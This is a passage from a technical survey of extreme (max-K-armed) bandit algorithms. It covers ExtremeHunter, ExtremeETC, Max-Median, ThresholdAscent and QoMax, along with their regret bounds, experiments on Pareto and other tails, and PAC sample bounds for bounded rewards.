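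### Why the learner must know b

Carpentier and Kim show that a learner that doesn't know ρ can estimate α almost as accurately as one that does. Using a method that goes back to Oleg Lepski, the learner compares its estimates at different levels and picks the lowest level whose estimate agrees with those at all higher levels, allowing for random error. In the table for the Burr tail, the estimate of 1.12 at the lowest levels clearly conflicts with 1.55 at the next pair, so the learner moves up. This method increases the error by a factor of (ln ln T)^(ρ/(2ρ+1)), which is only about 1.4 for a million rewards and ρ = 1. Carpentier and Kim also prove that no estimator can avoid this factor.

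But ExtremeHunter also needs a measure of how accurate its estimate is. Suppose one arm has the exact Pareto tail x^(-2), while another has the same tail up to x = 10 and then falls as x^(-1.99). With C′ = 1, both arms satisfy the second-order condition for ρ = 1, but only the exact Pareto arm satisfies it for ρ = 2. Of a million rewards from either arm, about 10,000 exceed 10. An exponent estimated from those rewards has a standard error of about 0.02, which is too large to distinguish 1.99 from 2.

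If the learner knew that the tail was exactly Pareto, it could use all million rewards and report an interval of about 2 ± 0.004. For the arm with the bend, almost the same calculation gives almost the same interval, which does not contain the true value of 1.99. An interval that is safe for both arms has to be wider, even when the arm is exactly Pareto. The learner can't tell from the data which width is appropriate, so it has to choose in advance by setting b.

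*Adaptive confidence intervals for the tail coefficient* (Carpentier and Kim, 2013) proves this in general. No test can reliably distinguish between two values of ρ across all tails that satisfy the second-order condition, and no confidence interval for α can both be valid for all of them and adjust its width to the true ρ. Such intervals become possible if we exclude tails that satisfy the condition only with a smaller ρ but lie very close to tails with a larger one. The excluded band has width of order T^(-b/(2b+1)), up to a logarithmic factor, where b is the smaller ρ. Alternatively, we can assume that the leading deviation from C x^(-α) is exactly proportional to x^(-α(1+ρ)). Hall and Welsh showed in 1985 that ρ can then be estimated consistently.

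### From a growing regret bound to a vanishing one

Write α for the smallest tail index among the arms, and assume that it exceeds 1. For long horizons, Carpentier and Valko's 2014 bound on ExtremeHunter's extreme regret is of order

n^(1/((1+b)α)).

This grows with n, but more slowly than the best arm's expected maximum, which is of order n^(1/α). The regret therefore vanishes in the weak sense. The growth comes from the cut-off level in their approximation of the expected maximum, not from the algorithm.

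With their sharper approximation, Achab and colleagues prove a bound of order

(ln n)^(2(2b+1)/b) n^(-(1-1/α)) + n^(-(b-1/α))

for the same algorithm, assuming that the smallest tail index is unique. For α = 1.5 and b = 1, the bound changes from n^(1/3) to (ln n)^6 n^(-1/3), so extreme regret vanishes in the strong sense.

The term with the logarithm is the price of the initial phase. Achab and colleagues show that when n is large and the estimates stay within their margins, ExtremeHunter pulls only the best arm after this phase. It therefore uses (K − 1)N pulls on other arms. By the growth formula, losing m pulls lowers the best arm's expected maximum by about E[M_n] m/(αn). With m = (K − 1)N and E[M_n] of order n^(1/α), the loss is of order

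N n^(1/α)/n = A (ln n)^(2(2b+1)/b) n^(-(1-1/α))

for a fixed number of arms. The pulls spent on exploration increase with n, but the value of each one falls faster in the long run. The long run may be very long, though. For α = 1.5 and b = 1, the expression (ln n)^6 n^(-1/3) increases until n reaches about 66 million and only then begins to fall.

The other term, n^(-(b-1/α)), is the error from replacing the true expected maximum with the Fréchet formula. It grows if b is below 1/α. However, comparing the learner with the oracle doesn't require this approximation, because both sample the same best arm. Suppose rewards are positive and continuous. The largest of n rewards is equally likely to be in any position, so it falls among the last m with probability m/n, whatever its size. Removing these m rewards therefore lowers the expected maximum by at most (m/n) E[M_n]. For bounded rewards, Rezaei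 Balef and colleagues similarly bound the regret by the highest upper limit times the share of pulls spent on inferior arms.

### ExtremeETC

If ExtremeHunter almost always pulls the same arm after the initial phase, continuing to update its estimates brings little benefit. Achab and colleagues therefore propose ExtremeETC, an explore-then-commit version that pulls each arm N times, calculates the indices once, and then pulls the arm with the highest index for the rest of the horizon.

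ExtremeETC has the same upper bound on extreme regret as ExtremeHunter but runs much faster. In every round, ExtremeHunter goes through all the rewards of the most recently pulled arm, so its running time over n rounds grows as n², and it has to store all n rewards. ExtremeETC's time and memory grow only as a power of ln n.

Committing to one arm also simplifies the analysis, because the regret bound by Baudry and colleagues applies directly. That bound is the value of the exploratory pulls plus the loss from a wrong choice. The argument about positions bounds the first term by (KN/n) E[M_n], without the Fréchet formula. Achab and colleagues set δ = n^(-2α/(α-1)), which makes the second term much smaller than that bound. ExtremeETC's regret is therefore of order (ln n)^(2(2b+1)/b) n^(-(1-1/α)) for every positive b, so it vanishes even when b is below 1/α.

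This choice of δ depends on the unknown α, whereas the 2014 paper's depends only on n and K. Both algorithms also need the constants in the margins and in N, so knowing b, which their guarantees require, isn't enough to run them exactly as the theory prescribes.

### A lower bound for two algorithms

Achab and colleagues also prove that the extreme regret of ExtremeHunter and ExtremeETC is at least of order

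(ln n)^(2(2b+1)/b) n^(-(1-1/α)),

provided that b is at least 1 and that the second-smallest tail index exceeds 2α²/(α − 1). This matches their upper bound, but the conditions are restrictive. With b at least 1, every arm must have ρ ≥ 1, which excludes the Burr tail in the example. The required second index is 9 for α = 1.5 and 24.2 for α = 1.1, and it is never below 8. A problem with arms of α = 1.5 and α = 3 is not covered.

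The large difference between the indices makes the learner's largest reward almost certain to come from the best arm. Otherwise, the exploratory pulls might produce the maximum and make up for part of the loss. A direct calculation suggests that a smaller difference would be enough. Once the largest reward so far is of order n^(1/α), another pull of an arm with index α′ raises it by an average of order n^(-(α′-1)/α), compared with n^(-(α-1)/α) for the best arm. An inferior arm's contribution is therefore negligible at long horizons for any α′ above α.

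The lower bound applies only to ExtremeHunter and ExtremeETC. Both must pull every arm N times, so they incur the loss from those pulls even if they could have identified the best arm sooner. A learner with a shorter initial phase can do better.

Suppose the learner pulls each arm m = (ln n)² times, uses Carpentier and Kim's estimator to estimate each α from the numbers of rewards above ln m and above e ln m, and commits to the arm with the smallest estimate. These thresholds rise with m, so each estimate approaches the true α, but they rise slowly enough that many rewards still exceed them when n is large. If the smallest α is unique, the probability of choosing the wrong arm eventually falls faster than any power of n. The extreme regret is then of order (ln n)² n^(-(1-1/α)), which is below the lower bound for ExtremeHunter and ExtremeETC for large n.

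This rule also needs no value of b, because it compares estimates without calculating margins. The impossibility result rules out confidence intervals that adapt to ρ, but the learner can choose the right arm without them. However, the learner has no assurance at a particular horizon, because it can't tell from the data whether n is large enough for the levels to be in the power-law part of the tail.

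Some exploration is still unavoidable. After m pulls of each arm, the probability that the samples are misleading typically falls no faster than e^(-cm), where c depends on the arms. A mistake adds extreme regret on the order of n^(1/α), so keeping the expected regret from mistakes small takes at least on the order of ln n pulls. This suggests, but does not prove, that no learner that performs well on all such problems can have an extreme regret below the order of (ln n) n^(-(1-1/α)).

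Research from 2024 to 2026 does not appear to have produced a lower bound for every algorithm under power-law rewards. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) has a general lower bound for the largest reward, but its arms have rewards that increase with diminishing returns the more often the learner pulls them, as when someone trains one of several machine-learning models. In the worst case, the learner's expected largest reward is at most 2/√K times the best possible. This problem is difficult because the learner must pull an arm many times before its rewards become large, which is not the case when rewards are independent draws from a fixed tail. *Improving Monte Carlo Tree Search for Symbolic Regression* (2025) and Rezaei Balef and colleagues give upper rather than lower bounds on extreme regret, and both results are for bounded rewards.

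### Turning the problem into one about means

Achab and colleagues also show how a learner can find the heaviest tail without estimating any exponent. It chooses a threshold u and replaces every reward of u or less with zero. For a power-law arm with a high threshold, the mean of the new reward is about

C α/(α − 1) × u^(-(α-1)).

This falls more slowly with u when α is smaller. Above some threshold, the arm with the smallest α therefore has the highest mean, and the learner can look for it with an algorithm designed to maximize total reward. Since the new rewards still have power-law tails, Achab and colleagues use Robust UCB.

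The three Pareto arms introduced earlier, with α = 15, 1.5 and 10, show the effect. The arm with the heaviest tail has the lowest ordinary mean. But with a threshold of 10.9, its mean is still about 0.9, while the other two means are below 0.0001. The gap is now large, but the learner gets a nonzero reward from the best arm only about once in 36 pulls.

To be certain that the ranking is right, Achab and colleagues require u to exceed all of the following:

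- 1
- (2C′/C_min)^(1/ρ_min)
- (3 C_max/C_min)^(1/(α_2-α_1)),

where C_min and C_max are the smallest and largest values of C, ρ_min is the smallest ρ, and α_1 and α_2 are the two smallest tail indices. The learner would have to know how far apart these indices are, although the purpose of sampling is to find out which arm has the smallest one. The condition can also be far stricter than necessary. For two Pareto arms with C = 1 and indices of 1.5 and 1.6, it requires a threshold above 59,049, which the better arm exceeds only once in about 14 million pulls. In fact, any threshold of at least 1 would rank these two arms correctly.

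Robust UCB also requires a moment order p below α_1 and a bound on the corresponding moment. Achab and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption but consider the comparison fair because ExtremeHunter and ExtremeETC also have strong requirements. They suggest choosing the threshold u by plotting a quantity such as the estimated α against u and taking the lowest u at which the estimate is stable, but they do not analyze this procedure.

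With a suitable fixed threshold, Robust UCB pulls each inferior arm on the order of ln n times on average, compared with at least (ln n)^4 times for ExtremeHunter and ExtremeETC, ignoring constants. This is enough for extreme regret to vanish in the weak sense, because inferior arms then rarely receive more than a small share of the pulls. But the average number of pulls gives too little information about rare runs in which the learner neglects the best arm, and when tails are heavy, these runs could keep the regret from vanishing in the strong sense. Achab and colleagues leave open whether they do.

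### Experiments

Carpentier and Valko tested ExtremeHunter with b = 1 over 10,000 pulls and averaged the results of 1,000 simulations. Their first test used three exact Pareto arms with C = 1 and tail indices of 5, 1.1 and 2. ExtremeHunter eventually gave most of its pulls to the arm with α = 1.1, but an ordinary UCB rule found this arm sooner. When all arms are exactly Pareto with the same C, the arm with the heaviest tail also has the highest mean, so maximizing the mean reward leads to the right arm.

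In the second test, the arm with α = 1.1 returned 0 four times out of five, which lowered its mean to 2.2, below the mean of 3 for an exact Pareto arm with α = 1.5. Its expected maximum over 10,000 pulls was still about 10,500, compared with about 1,240 for the other arm. UCB settled on the arm with the higher mean. ExtremeHunter did best, and it also beat UCB on recorded network traffic.

Baudry and colleagues later repeated both tests with newer algorithms that compare tails directly. ExtremeHunter and ExtremeETC did best when the best arm usually returned 0. But the newer algorithms did better on five exact Pareto arms with indices from 1.1 to 2.3, although these arms satisfy every assumption behind ExtremeHunter. So estimating an exponent and adding a margin can be wasteful even when the model is correct.

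Achab and colleagues ran ExtremeETC, Robust UCB with a threshold, and uniformly random pulls on their three Pareto arms for 100,000 pulls, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. They set b = 1 for ExtremeETC, whose initial phase took about 7,000 pulls in total. This corresponds to a constant A of about 0.001. They gave Robust UCB the exact bound on the moment of order 1.4 and a threshold calculated from the true parameters, information that would not be available in practice.

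By the growth formula, ExtremeETC's roughly 4,700 pulls of inferior arms should lower the expected maximum of 5,800 by about 180, or 3%. Pulling arms at random gives the best arm only a third of the horizon and should lower the maximum by about 3,000. Within a run, the number of exploratory pulls is fixed, so the regret after t rounds should fall as t^(-(1-1/α)) = t^(-1/3) once exploration ends. On a log-log plot, this is a line with slope −1/3. Achab and colleagues fitted a line to the second half of the horizon and found a slope of −0.333, with a coefficient of determination of 0.97.

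The agreement supports the theory, but less strongly than the three digits suggest. The fit covers only one doubling of t, over which the predicted regret falls by about a fifth. The largest reward also has infinite variance when α = 1.5, so an average of 1,000 independent maxima typically differs from the true mean by about 200, which is as large as the regret itself. The high coefficient of determination doesn't rule out such an error, because each run carries its largest reward forward from round to round, so the points on the line share most of their errors. Comparing the learner with the oracle on the same random rewards would remove much of this noise.

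## Comparing tails without estimating an exponent

To find the largest single reward, a learner only has to identify the arm with the heaviest tail, which it can do by comparing the arms' rewards directly, without knowing any arm's exponent. The algorithms below use only the order of the rewards, so applying the same increasing function, such as the logarithm, to every reward would not change which arms they pull. The same rule can therefore handle power-law, exponential and normal tails.

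### Why raw maxima are a poor guide

The simplest rule is to pull each arm m times and choose the arm with the larger maximum. Suppose two arms have exact Pareto tails x^(-α_1) and x^(-α_2), with α_1 < α_2. As before, each arm's tail function, evaluated at its largest reward, is approximately Z/m, where Z has an exponential distribution with mean 1. The arm with the lighter tail has the larger maximum when

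Z_2 < Z_1^(1+δ) m^(-δ), where δ = α_2/α_1 − 1.

Baudry and colleagues call δ the tail gap because it plays the same role as the difference between two means in an ordinary bandit problem. For large m, the chance of a wrong order is about Γ(2 + δ) m^(-δ).

With α_1 = 1.5 and α_2 = 2, the tail gap is 1/3 and the formula becomes 1.19 m^(-1/3). The wrong arm has the larger maximum about 19% of the time after 100 pulls of each arm, 10% after 1,000 and 1.2% after a million. Halving the error takes eight times as many pulls. For exponents of 1.1 and 1.3, the tail gap is 0.18 and halving the error takes 45 times as many. By contrast, when a learner compares averages of bounded rewards, a fixed number of additional pulls halves the bound on the error.

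Baudry and colleagues prove an upper bound of order (ln m)^(1+δ) m^(-δ) for all power-law tails with different exponents, and for exponential tails if the ratio of the rates replaces α_2/α_1. Their proof uses a level slightly below the better arm's typical maximum, so that the better arm's maximum rarely falls below it and the other arm's rarely exceeds it. Their lower bound is only of order m^(-(1+δ)), because it considers one of the m rewards from the inferior arm. The Pareto calculation shows that the upper bound has the right power of m.

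If the exponents are equal, more pulls do not make comparing the arms' maxima more reliable. Suppose the tails are 1.1 x^(-α) and x^(-α). About 1/2.1, or 48%, of all the rewards above a high level come from the second arm, and the highest is equally likely to be any of them. The second arm therefore has the larger maximum about 48% of the time, however many rewards the learner collects.

### Tail dominance

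Baudry and colleagues assume only that one arm's tail dominates the others. Arm 1 dominates arm 2 if there are a factor c > 1 and a level x_0 such that

P(X_1 > x) > c P(X_2 > x) for all x > x_0.

Dominance is a relation between two arms that does not restrict the shape of either tail. The second-order Pareto condition requires a tail to approach C x^(-α) at a known minimum rate. The power-law assumption of Bhatt and colleagues drops the rate but still requires the constant C to exist. Dominance requires neither the rate nor the constant. For example, an arm whose tail is x^(-2) (2 + sin(ln x)) for large x dominates one whose tail is x^(-2)/2, even though the first tail is not regularly varying and its maxima therefore have no Fréchet limit. Among normal arms, the one with the largest variance dominates. Dominance also holds between power-law arms with equal exponents and different constants,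 although their tail gap is zero.

The fixed factor c still excludes some cases. The tail x^(-2) (1 + 1/ln x) is always above x^(-2), but their ratio approaches 1, so it does not dominate. Choosing the lighter of these two tails would reduce the expected maximum by an amount of order √n/ln n, which is negligible relative to the best possible expected maximum but grows without limit. A more practical problem is that x_0 can be arbitrarily high. Below x_0, the dominated arm may give larger rewards more often, and the learner cannot determine whether it has reached that level.

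### ThresholdAscent

In 2006, Streeter and Smith proposed ThresholdAscent, an early algorithm of this kind. The learner keeps raising a threshold so that only about 100 of its rewards so far lie above it. It counts each reward above the threshold as 1 and every other reward as 0. It then uses an optimistic rule for ordinary bandits to look for the arm most likely to exceed the threshold. On scheduling problems, ThresholdAscent outperformed each of the heuristics it was choosing among. Streeter and Smith did not prove a bound on its extreme regret.

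Keeping only 100 rewards limits what the learner can infer. If an arm has T pulls and h of the 100 highest rewards, its index is

(h + a + √(2ah + a²))/T,

where a = ln(20nK) at the recommended settings. Consider three arms and a horizon of 50,000, so that a is about 15, and suppose all 100 rewards come from the best arm. The numerator is then about 171 for the best arm and 30 for each of the others. Since the learner always pulls the arm with the highest index, the three indices stay roughly equal, and the pulls divide in the ratio 171 : 30 : 30. The best arm gets 74% of them.

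Baudry and colleagues measured the same figure, 74%, when they repeated Carpentier and Valko's first test, which used three exact Pareto arms. The calculation gives this share without any rounding, although Carpentier and Valko had suggested that ThresholdAscent performed poorly there because it rounds rewards to discrete levels. A longer horizon does not help, because a grows with n while the number of retained rewards stays fixed. Under power-law tails, the learner therefore keeps losing a substantial share of the best arm's expected maximum.

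### Max-Median

Max-Median, which Bhatt and colleagues posted in 2021, compares the arms at a level that rises as the learner gathers more data. The index of an arm with T_i pulls is its k-th largest reward, where k is T_i/T_min rounded down and T_min is the number of pulls of the least-pulled arm. If the least-pulled arm has 30 pulls, the learner compares its largest reward with the 100th-largest reward of an arm that has 3,000. Both estimate the level that an arm exceeds once in 30 pulls, so the comparison is fair. Comparing the two maxima would favor the arm with 3,000 pulls even if the arms were identical.

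In round t, the learner pulls a random arm with probability ε_t and otherwise pulls the arm with the highest index. Bhatt and colleagues suggest ε_t = 1/(t + 1). Over 50,000 rounds, these probabilities add up to about ten, so each of five arms gets about two random pulls. If an arm looks bad at first, T_min can stay very small. When T_min is 1, the index of every arm is its smallest reward, which contains almost no information about the upper tail.

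Bhatt and colleagues state that extreme regret vanishes strongly for exponential tails and weakly for power-law tails, or strongly if the power-law tails satisfy a second-order condition. In an appendix to their 2022 paper, Baudry and colleagues question a step in the proof for exponential tails.

The step bounds the probability that an inferior arm's index is too high. Take a level that each of the arm's rewards exceeds with probability of order T_min^(-(1+η)), for a small η > 0. After k pulls, the index is above this level only if at least k/T_min of the rewards are. Baudry and colleagues calculate that the best general bound on this probability is about

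exp(−η k ln(T_min)/T_min).

If k is close to T_min, a single high reward is enough to raise the index, and the bound is only T_min^(-η). The bounds for all k ≥ T_min sum to order T_min^(1-η)/ln T_min, which grows with T_min when η is small. But the proof requires the error probabilities to have a finite sum over all rounds, so that errors eventually stop. Bhatt and colleagues' bound, exp(−k^η/2), is much smaller, and Baudry and colleagues think it comes from confusing k/T_min with T_min.

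The objection concerns the proof and does not show that the theorem is false. Many of the events in the sum overlap, since one high reward can keep the index too high for many consecutive values of k, so a more careful argument might avoid the problem. The objection is also relevant to power-law tails, because taking logarithms of the rewards turns these into exponential tails without changing which arms Max-Median pulls. Bhatt and colleagues published the journal version of their paper in March 2023, a year after the objection, and there does not appear to be a separate reply.

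### The quantile of maxima

Baudry and colleagues return to comparing maxima but repeat the comparison many times. The learner divides an arm's rewards into g batches of m rewards, finds the maximum of each batch, and takes the q-quantile of the g maxima, which they call the quantile of maxima, or QoMax. When q = 1/2, this is a median of maxima, analogous to the median of means.

Suppose the better arm's batch maximum exceeds a certain level half the time. If the better arm's tail is c times as high as the other arm's at that level, the other arm's batch maximum stays below it with probability about (1/2)^(1/c), or 71% for c = 2. At a slightly lower level, the better arm's maximum stays below the level less than half the time, while the other arm's still stays below it more than half the time. Each batch therefore favors the right order by a fixed amount, which the learner can detect with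 enough batches.

Let p < 1/2 be the probability that one batch maximum of the better arm falls below this lower level. The median falls below it only if at least half of the g batch maxima do, and Chernoff's inequality bounds the probability of that by

(4p(1 − p))^(g/2).

A similar bound holds for the other arm exceeding the level. For a fixed batch size, the probability of ordering the arms wrongly therefore falls exponentially with the number of batches. For a single pair of maxima, it falls only as a power of m if there is a tail gap, and otherwise it may not approach zero.

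The difference is already large for modest samples. The table shows three ways of using 1,000 pulls of each Pareto arm, one with exponent 1.5 and the other with exponent 2.

| Batches | Rewards per batch | Chance of choosing the wrong arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 10 | 100 | 1% |
| 100 | 10 | less than 0.01% |

For exact Pareto arms, small batches work well because the arm with the heavier tail is more likely to exceed any given level. Baudry and colleagues note that batches of three are large enough for these two exponents. In general, a batch must be large enough for its maximum to reach the levels that the better arm is more likely to exceed, and the required size depends on the unknown distributions.

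### QoMax-ETC

QoMax-ETC is an explore-then-commit algorithm. The learner pulls every arm gm times, in g batches of m pulls, calculates each arm's QoMax, and then pulls the arm with the highest value for the rest of the horizon. Baudry and colleagues recommend g = (ln n)² and m = ln n, where n is the horizon. For n = 50,000, this gives 117 batches of about 11 rewards, or nearly 1,300 exploratory pulls per arm.

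They prove that extreme regret vanishes strongly under dominance alone, provided that the best arm's expected maximum grows more slowly than n and that losing the exploratory pulls has a negligible effect on that maximum. Power-law arms with α > 1, exponential arms and normal arms meet both conditions. The proof requires m to grow without limit, at any rate, and g to grow faster than ln n. The probability of a wrong choice is then at most of order exp(−cg), for some constant c > 0, so it falls faster than any power of n and still tends to zero when multiplied by the best arm's expected maximum.

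If there is a positive tail gap, c can be as large as desired once m is large enough, and on the order of ln n batches are enough. Exploration then takes only slightly more than ln n pulls per arm, which is close to the rough minimum that the risk of misleading samples suggests. ExtremeETC's guarantee requires at least (ln n)^4 pulls per arm. But the QoMax guarantee holds only once m is large enough, and the learner can't calculate how large that is.

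### QoMax-SDA

QoMax-ETC requires the horizon in advance and can't correct a wrong choice. QoMax-SDA avoids both problems. It proceeds in rounds. Each time the learner selects an arm, QoMax-SDA adds one reward to every existing batch of that arm. After s selections, an arm has about s^γ batches of s rewards. Baudry and colleagues set γ = 2/3, so an arm selected 27 times has nine batches of 27 rewards.

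In each round r, the learner compares the leader, which is the arm selected most often so far, with every other arm. It calculates the other arm's QoMax from all of that arm's rewards and the leader's from an equally large subsample, made up of the latest rewards in the leader's first few batches. The learner then selects every arm that beats the leader and every arm selected fewer than (ln r)^(1/γ) times so far. If no arm qualifies, it selects the leader.

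Using the latest rewards also saves memory. Once a batch receives a reward larger than an earlier one, the earlier reward can no longer be the maximum of a subsample that ends with the latest reward, so the learner can delete it. The i-th most recent reward is still needed only if it is the largest of the last i, which has probability 1/i. The learner therefore stores only about ln N rewards on average from a batch of N. In simulations with batches of up to 50,000 rewards, Baudry and colleagues observed at most 23 stored rewards. Max-Median, like ExtremeHunter, has to store every reward.

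The guarantees for exponential and power-law tails are as follows.

| Algorithm | Needs the horizon | Exponential tails | Power-law tails, α > 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThresholdAscent | yes | none | none |
| Max-Median | no | strong, but proof in doubt | weak; strong under a second-order condition |
| QoMax-ETC | yes | strong | strong |
| QoMax-SDA | no | strong | weak |

QoMax-SDA has only the weak guarantee for power-law tails because its choices and its later rewards are not independent. QoMax-ETC chooses an arm using only exploratory rewards, so the expected loss from a wrong choice is at most the probability of that choice times the best arm's expected maximum. QoMax-SDA keeps using new rewards to choose arms, so the proof does not rule out that it pulls the best arm too rarely in the same runs in which that arm would have given a very large reward.

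Baudry and colleagues choose a cut-off and separately bound the contribution of rewards above it. This contribution is negligible for exponential tails but not for power-law tails. For α = 1.5 and γ = 2/3, the resulting bound on extreme regret is of order n^(1/2), apart from logarithmic factors. The best arm's expected maximum grows as n^(2/3), so the ratio of the bound to this maximum tends to zero, but only as n^(-1/6).

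Baudry and colleagues think the true regret is lower. The learner neglects the best arm when that arm's rewards have been unusually low, so neglect and an enormous reward should seldom coincide. They could not prove this, but they expect that a proof would lead to a strong guarantee. Even then, multiplying their current bound on the probability of neglect by the expected maximum gives a vanishing loss, with few enough pulls of other arms, only if α exceeds 2 + γ, or about 2.67. Heavier tails would also require a sharper bound on that probability.

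### Five Pareto arms

Baudry and colleagues' first experiment, taken from Bhatt and colleagues, has five arms whose rewards follow exact Pareto distributions with exponents of 1.1, 1.3, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.3. They extended the horizon to 50,000 pulls and ran each algorithm 10,000 times. The table gives the share of pulls that went to the best arm and the median across runs of the largest reward. Always pulling the best arm would give a median of about 26,100.

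| Algorithm | Average share | Share at the 10th percentile of runs | Median largest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| QoMax-SDA, q = 0.5 | 92% | 90% | 24,500 |
| QoMax-SDA, q = 0.9 | 93% | 87% | 23,900 |
| QoMax-ETC, q = 0.5 | 89% | 90% | 23,200 |
| QoMax-ETC, q = 0.9 | 88% | 90% | 23,000 |
| ExtremeHunter | 79% | 5% | 20,800 |
| ExtremeETC | 71% | 3% | 18,300 |
| Max-Median | 72% | 0% | 18,000 |
| ThresholdAscent | 53% | 50% | 15,600 |

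The main difference is reliability. Max-Median usually gave nearly all its pulls to one arm, but in at least a quarter of the runs it pulled the best arm fewer than 35 times. It was competitive up to about 10,000 pulls and then almost stopped improving, as we would expect if forced exploration provides only about two further pulls per arm. The original experiments used 5,000 pulls, too few to show this slowdown.

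The theory accounts well for QoMax-ETC's results. With 117 batches of 11 rewards, comparing the medians of the batch maxima should misrank the two heaviest tails in about 0.6% of runs, and the observed rate was below 1%. Comparing the raw maxima of the same roughly 1,300 rewards would misrank them in about 22% of runs.

Average rewards are much less informative than medians here. QoMax-SDA had an average maximum of 185,200 with q = 0.5 and 104,200 with q = 0.9, but fewer than 1% of the runs produced most of that difference. The two versions had nearly the same distribution of maxima up to the 99th percentile.

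The comparison with ExtremeHunter and ExtremeETC depends partly on tuning. The theoretical settings for these two algorithms are impractical at this horizon, so Baudry and colleagues shortened the initial phase to (ln n)³ pulls per arm and set the constants in the safety margins to 0.001. They also chose γ = 2/3 for QoMax-SDA because it worked well across their experiments, which may give QoMax-SDA a slight advantage.

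### Other tails and equal exponents

QoMax-SDA also did best with ten exponential arms, pulling the best arm about 80% of the time, compared with 15% for ExtremeHunter. With 20 normal arms that had equal means but different variances, the two versions of QoMax-SDA reached 76% and 84%, while QoMax-ETC reached only 48% because exploring 20 arms took about half the horizon. Max-Median almost never pulled the best arm. With so many arms, at least one is likely to have a single pull, so Max-Median compares the arms' smallest rewards and favors the arm with the lowest variance. Bhatt and colleagues had reported better results for this problem, and Baudry and colleagues could not explain the discrepancy.

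Another experiment has five arms with lighter tails and two with α = 1.4, so there is no tail gap between the top two. One of them has C = 1.1 and the other has C = 1. A calculation for QoMax-ETC with q = 0.5 predicts the right choice between them in about 69% of runs, and the reported share of pulls implies about 70%. Reducing the error rate to 5% would take about 1,200 batches instead of 117. A wrong choice matters little, though, because the better arm's expected maximum is only 7% higher.

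Max-Median had the highest share of pulls on the best arm in this experiment, 86%, but probably because of the arms' smallest rewards rather than their tails. When the least-pulled arm has only one pull, Max-Median compares the smallest reward seen from each arm. This favors the best arm, a Pareto arm with C = 1.1, because it never gives a reward below 1.07, while the other arms' smallest rewards approach 1.

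### When estimating the exponent works better

The comparison methods do badly in Carpentier and Valko's second test, where the arm with the heaviest tail usually returns 0. Over 50,000 pulls, ExtremeHunter gave the best arm 87% of its pulls and ExtremeETC gave it 79%. ThresholdAscent gave it 43%, QoMax-SDA gave it 36% with q = 0.9 and 14% with q = 0.5, and Max-Median gave it 1%. QoMax-ETC with q = 0.5 committed to a wrong arm in nearly every run.

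The best arm's tail is 0.2 x^(-1.1), which exceeds its main rival's tail, x^(-1.5), only above x = 56. The rival gives a reward that high about once in 418 pulls. Each batch needs about 290 rewards for the median of the batch maxima to reach this level, whereas QoMax-ETC used 11. At the 90th percentile, 44 rewards are enough, which explains why q = 0.9 helped. When Baudry and colleagues required at least 100 rewards per batch, QoMax-SDA with q = 0.9 gave the best arm 60% of its pulls. But a hundred batches of 290 rewards would take 29,000 pulls per arm, more than half the horizon.

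ExtremeHunter can identify the best arm without reaching the crossing point. It estimates the exponent from roughly the highest 5% of each arm's rewards, and in that range the best arm already follows a power law with α = 1.1. It then extrapolates to the reward levels expected over the whole horizon. Direct comparison makes no assumption about levels beyond the data, so it works for more kinds of tails but can't predict a change in the order of two arms.

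### Newer algorithms

Work on new algorithms from 2024 to 2026, such as MaxUCB and the tree-search algorithm in *Improving Monte Carlo Tree Search for Symbolic Regression*, has focused mainly on bounded rewards. Rezaei Balef and colleagues tested MaxUCB against QoMax-SDA and Max-Median on choosing a type of machine-learning model while tuning its settings. Each pull tries one more setting of a model, and the reward is the resulting performance. They found that QoMax-SDA ranked among the worst methods, while Max-Median started well but declined because it sometimes failed to settle on the best arm.

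The test also included Quantile Bayes UCB, a 2024 algorithm that looks for the arm with the best high quantile and likewise assumes no particular form for the distribution. On one benchmark of 30 datasets, Quantile Bayes UCB beat a standard optimizer that searched all models together on 23 datasets. MaxUCB beat the optimizer on 24, QoMax-SDA on 9 and Max-Median on 6.

Runs in the data analysis had only 200 pulls, which puts QoMax-SDA at a severe disadvantage. By round 20, its recommended settings require selecting every arm six times, which takes about 20 pulls per arm. With ten arms, this forced exploration alone could use all 200 pulls. The rewards also cluster near each model's upper limit, so a few pulls often come close to an arm's maximum reward. This reduces the need for a method that protects against a single misleadingly large reward.

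## Bounded rewards and the search for the highest upper limit

When rewards have an upper limit, extreme regret vanishes for almost any learner that keeps sampling every arm, so it is a poor measure of how well the learner searches. A more useful measure is the number of samples the learner needs before its largest reward is within ε of the highest upper limit among the arms. David and Shimkin (2016), in *PAC Lower Bounds and Efficient Algorithms for The Max K-Armed Bandit Problem*, give the example of a search for a chemical compound. Chemists may test hundreds of thousands of compositions from several families of materials, and only the best composition matters. Each family is an arm, and each test is a pull.

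### A known bound on the tail

Write x_k* for the upper limit of arm k's rewards and x* for the highest of these limits. The learner knows none of the limits. But David and Shimkin assume that it knows a function G and a distance ε_0 such that, for every arm and every ε up to ε_0,

P(X_k > x_k* − ε) ≥ G(ε).

Their main example is the power bound from earlier, G(ε) = A ε^β. The bound is one-sided, so an arm may give far more rewards near its limit than G requires.

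The learner decides when to stop and then returns the largest reward it has seen. The procedure is (ε, δ)-correct if this reward exceeds x* − ε with probability at least 1 − δ. "PAC" in the paper's title stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual name for such guarantees.

### How far away an unseen limit can be

After N pulls of an arm, all N rewards lie more than u below the arm's limit with probability at most

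(1 − G(u))^N ≤ exp(−N G(u)).

Setting the right-hand side to e^(-L) gives G(u) = L/N. For G(ε) = A ε^β, this means

u = (L/(AN))^(1/β).

The arm's largest reward plus u is therefore an upper confidence bound on its limit. This bound falls below the limit with probability at most e^(-L). With A = β = 1, 1,000 pulls and a 5% risk of error, L is 3.0 and the margin u is 0.003.

Solving for N instead gives ln(1/δ)/(A ε^β), the number of pulls after which an arm's largest reward is within ε of its limit with probability at least 1 − δ. The table shows this number for A = 1 and δ = 0.05.

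| β | Pulls to get within 0.1 | Pulls to get within 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 | 30 | 300 |
| 2 | 300 | 30,000 |
| 5 | 300,000 | 3 × 10^10 |

For β = 1, the number of samples needed to get within ε of the limit grows as 1/ε, whereas estimating a mean to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound for averages, gives about 15,000 samples for an accuracy of 0.01 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Approaching the limit takes fewer samples because a single reward near it is enough, whereas an accurate average depends on many rewards. This advantage disappears at β = 2, and for larger β, approaching the limit takes more samples than estimating the mean.

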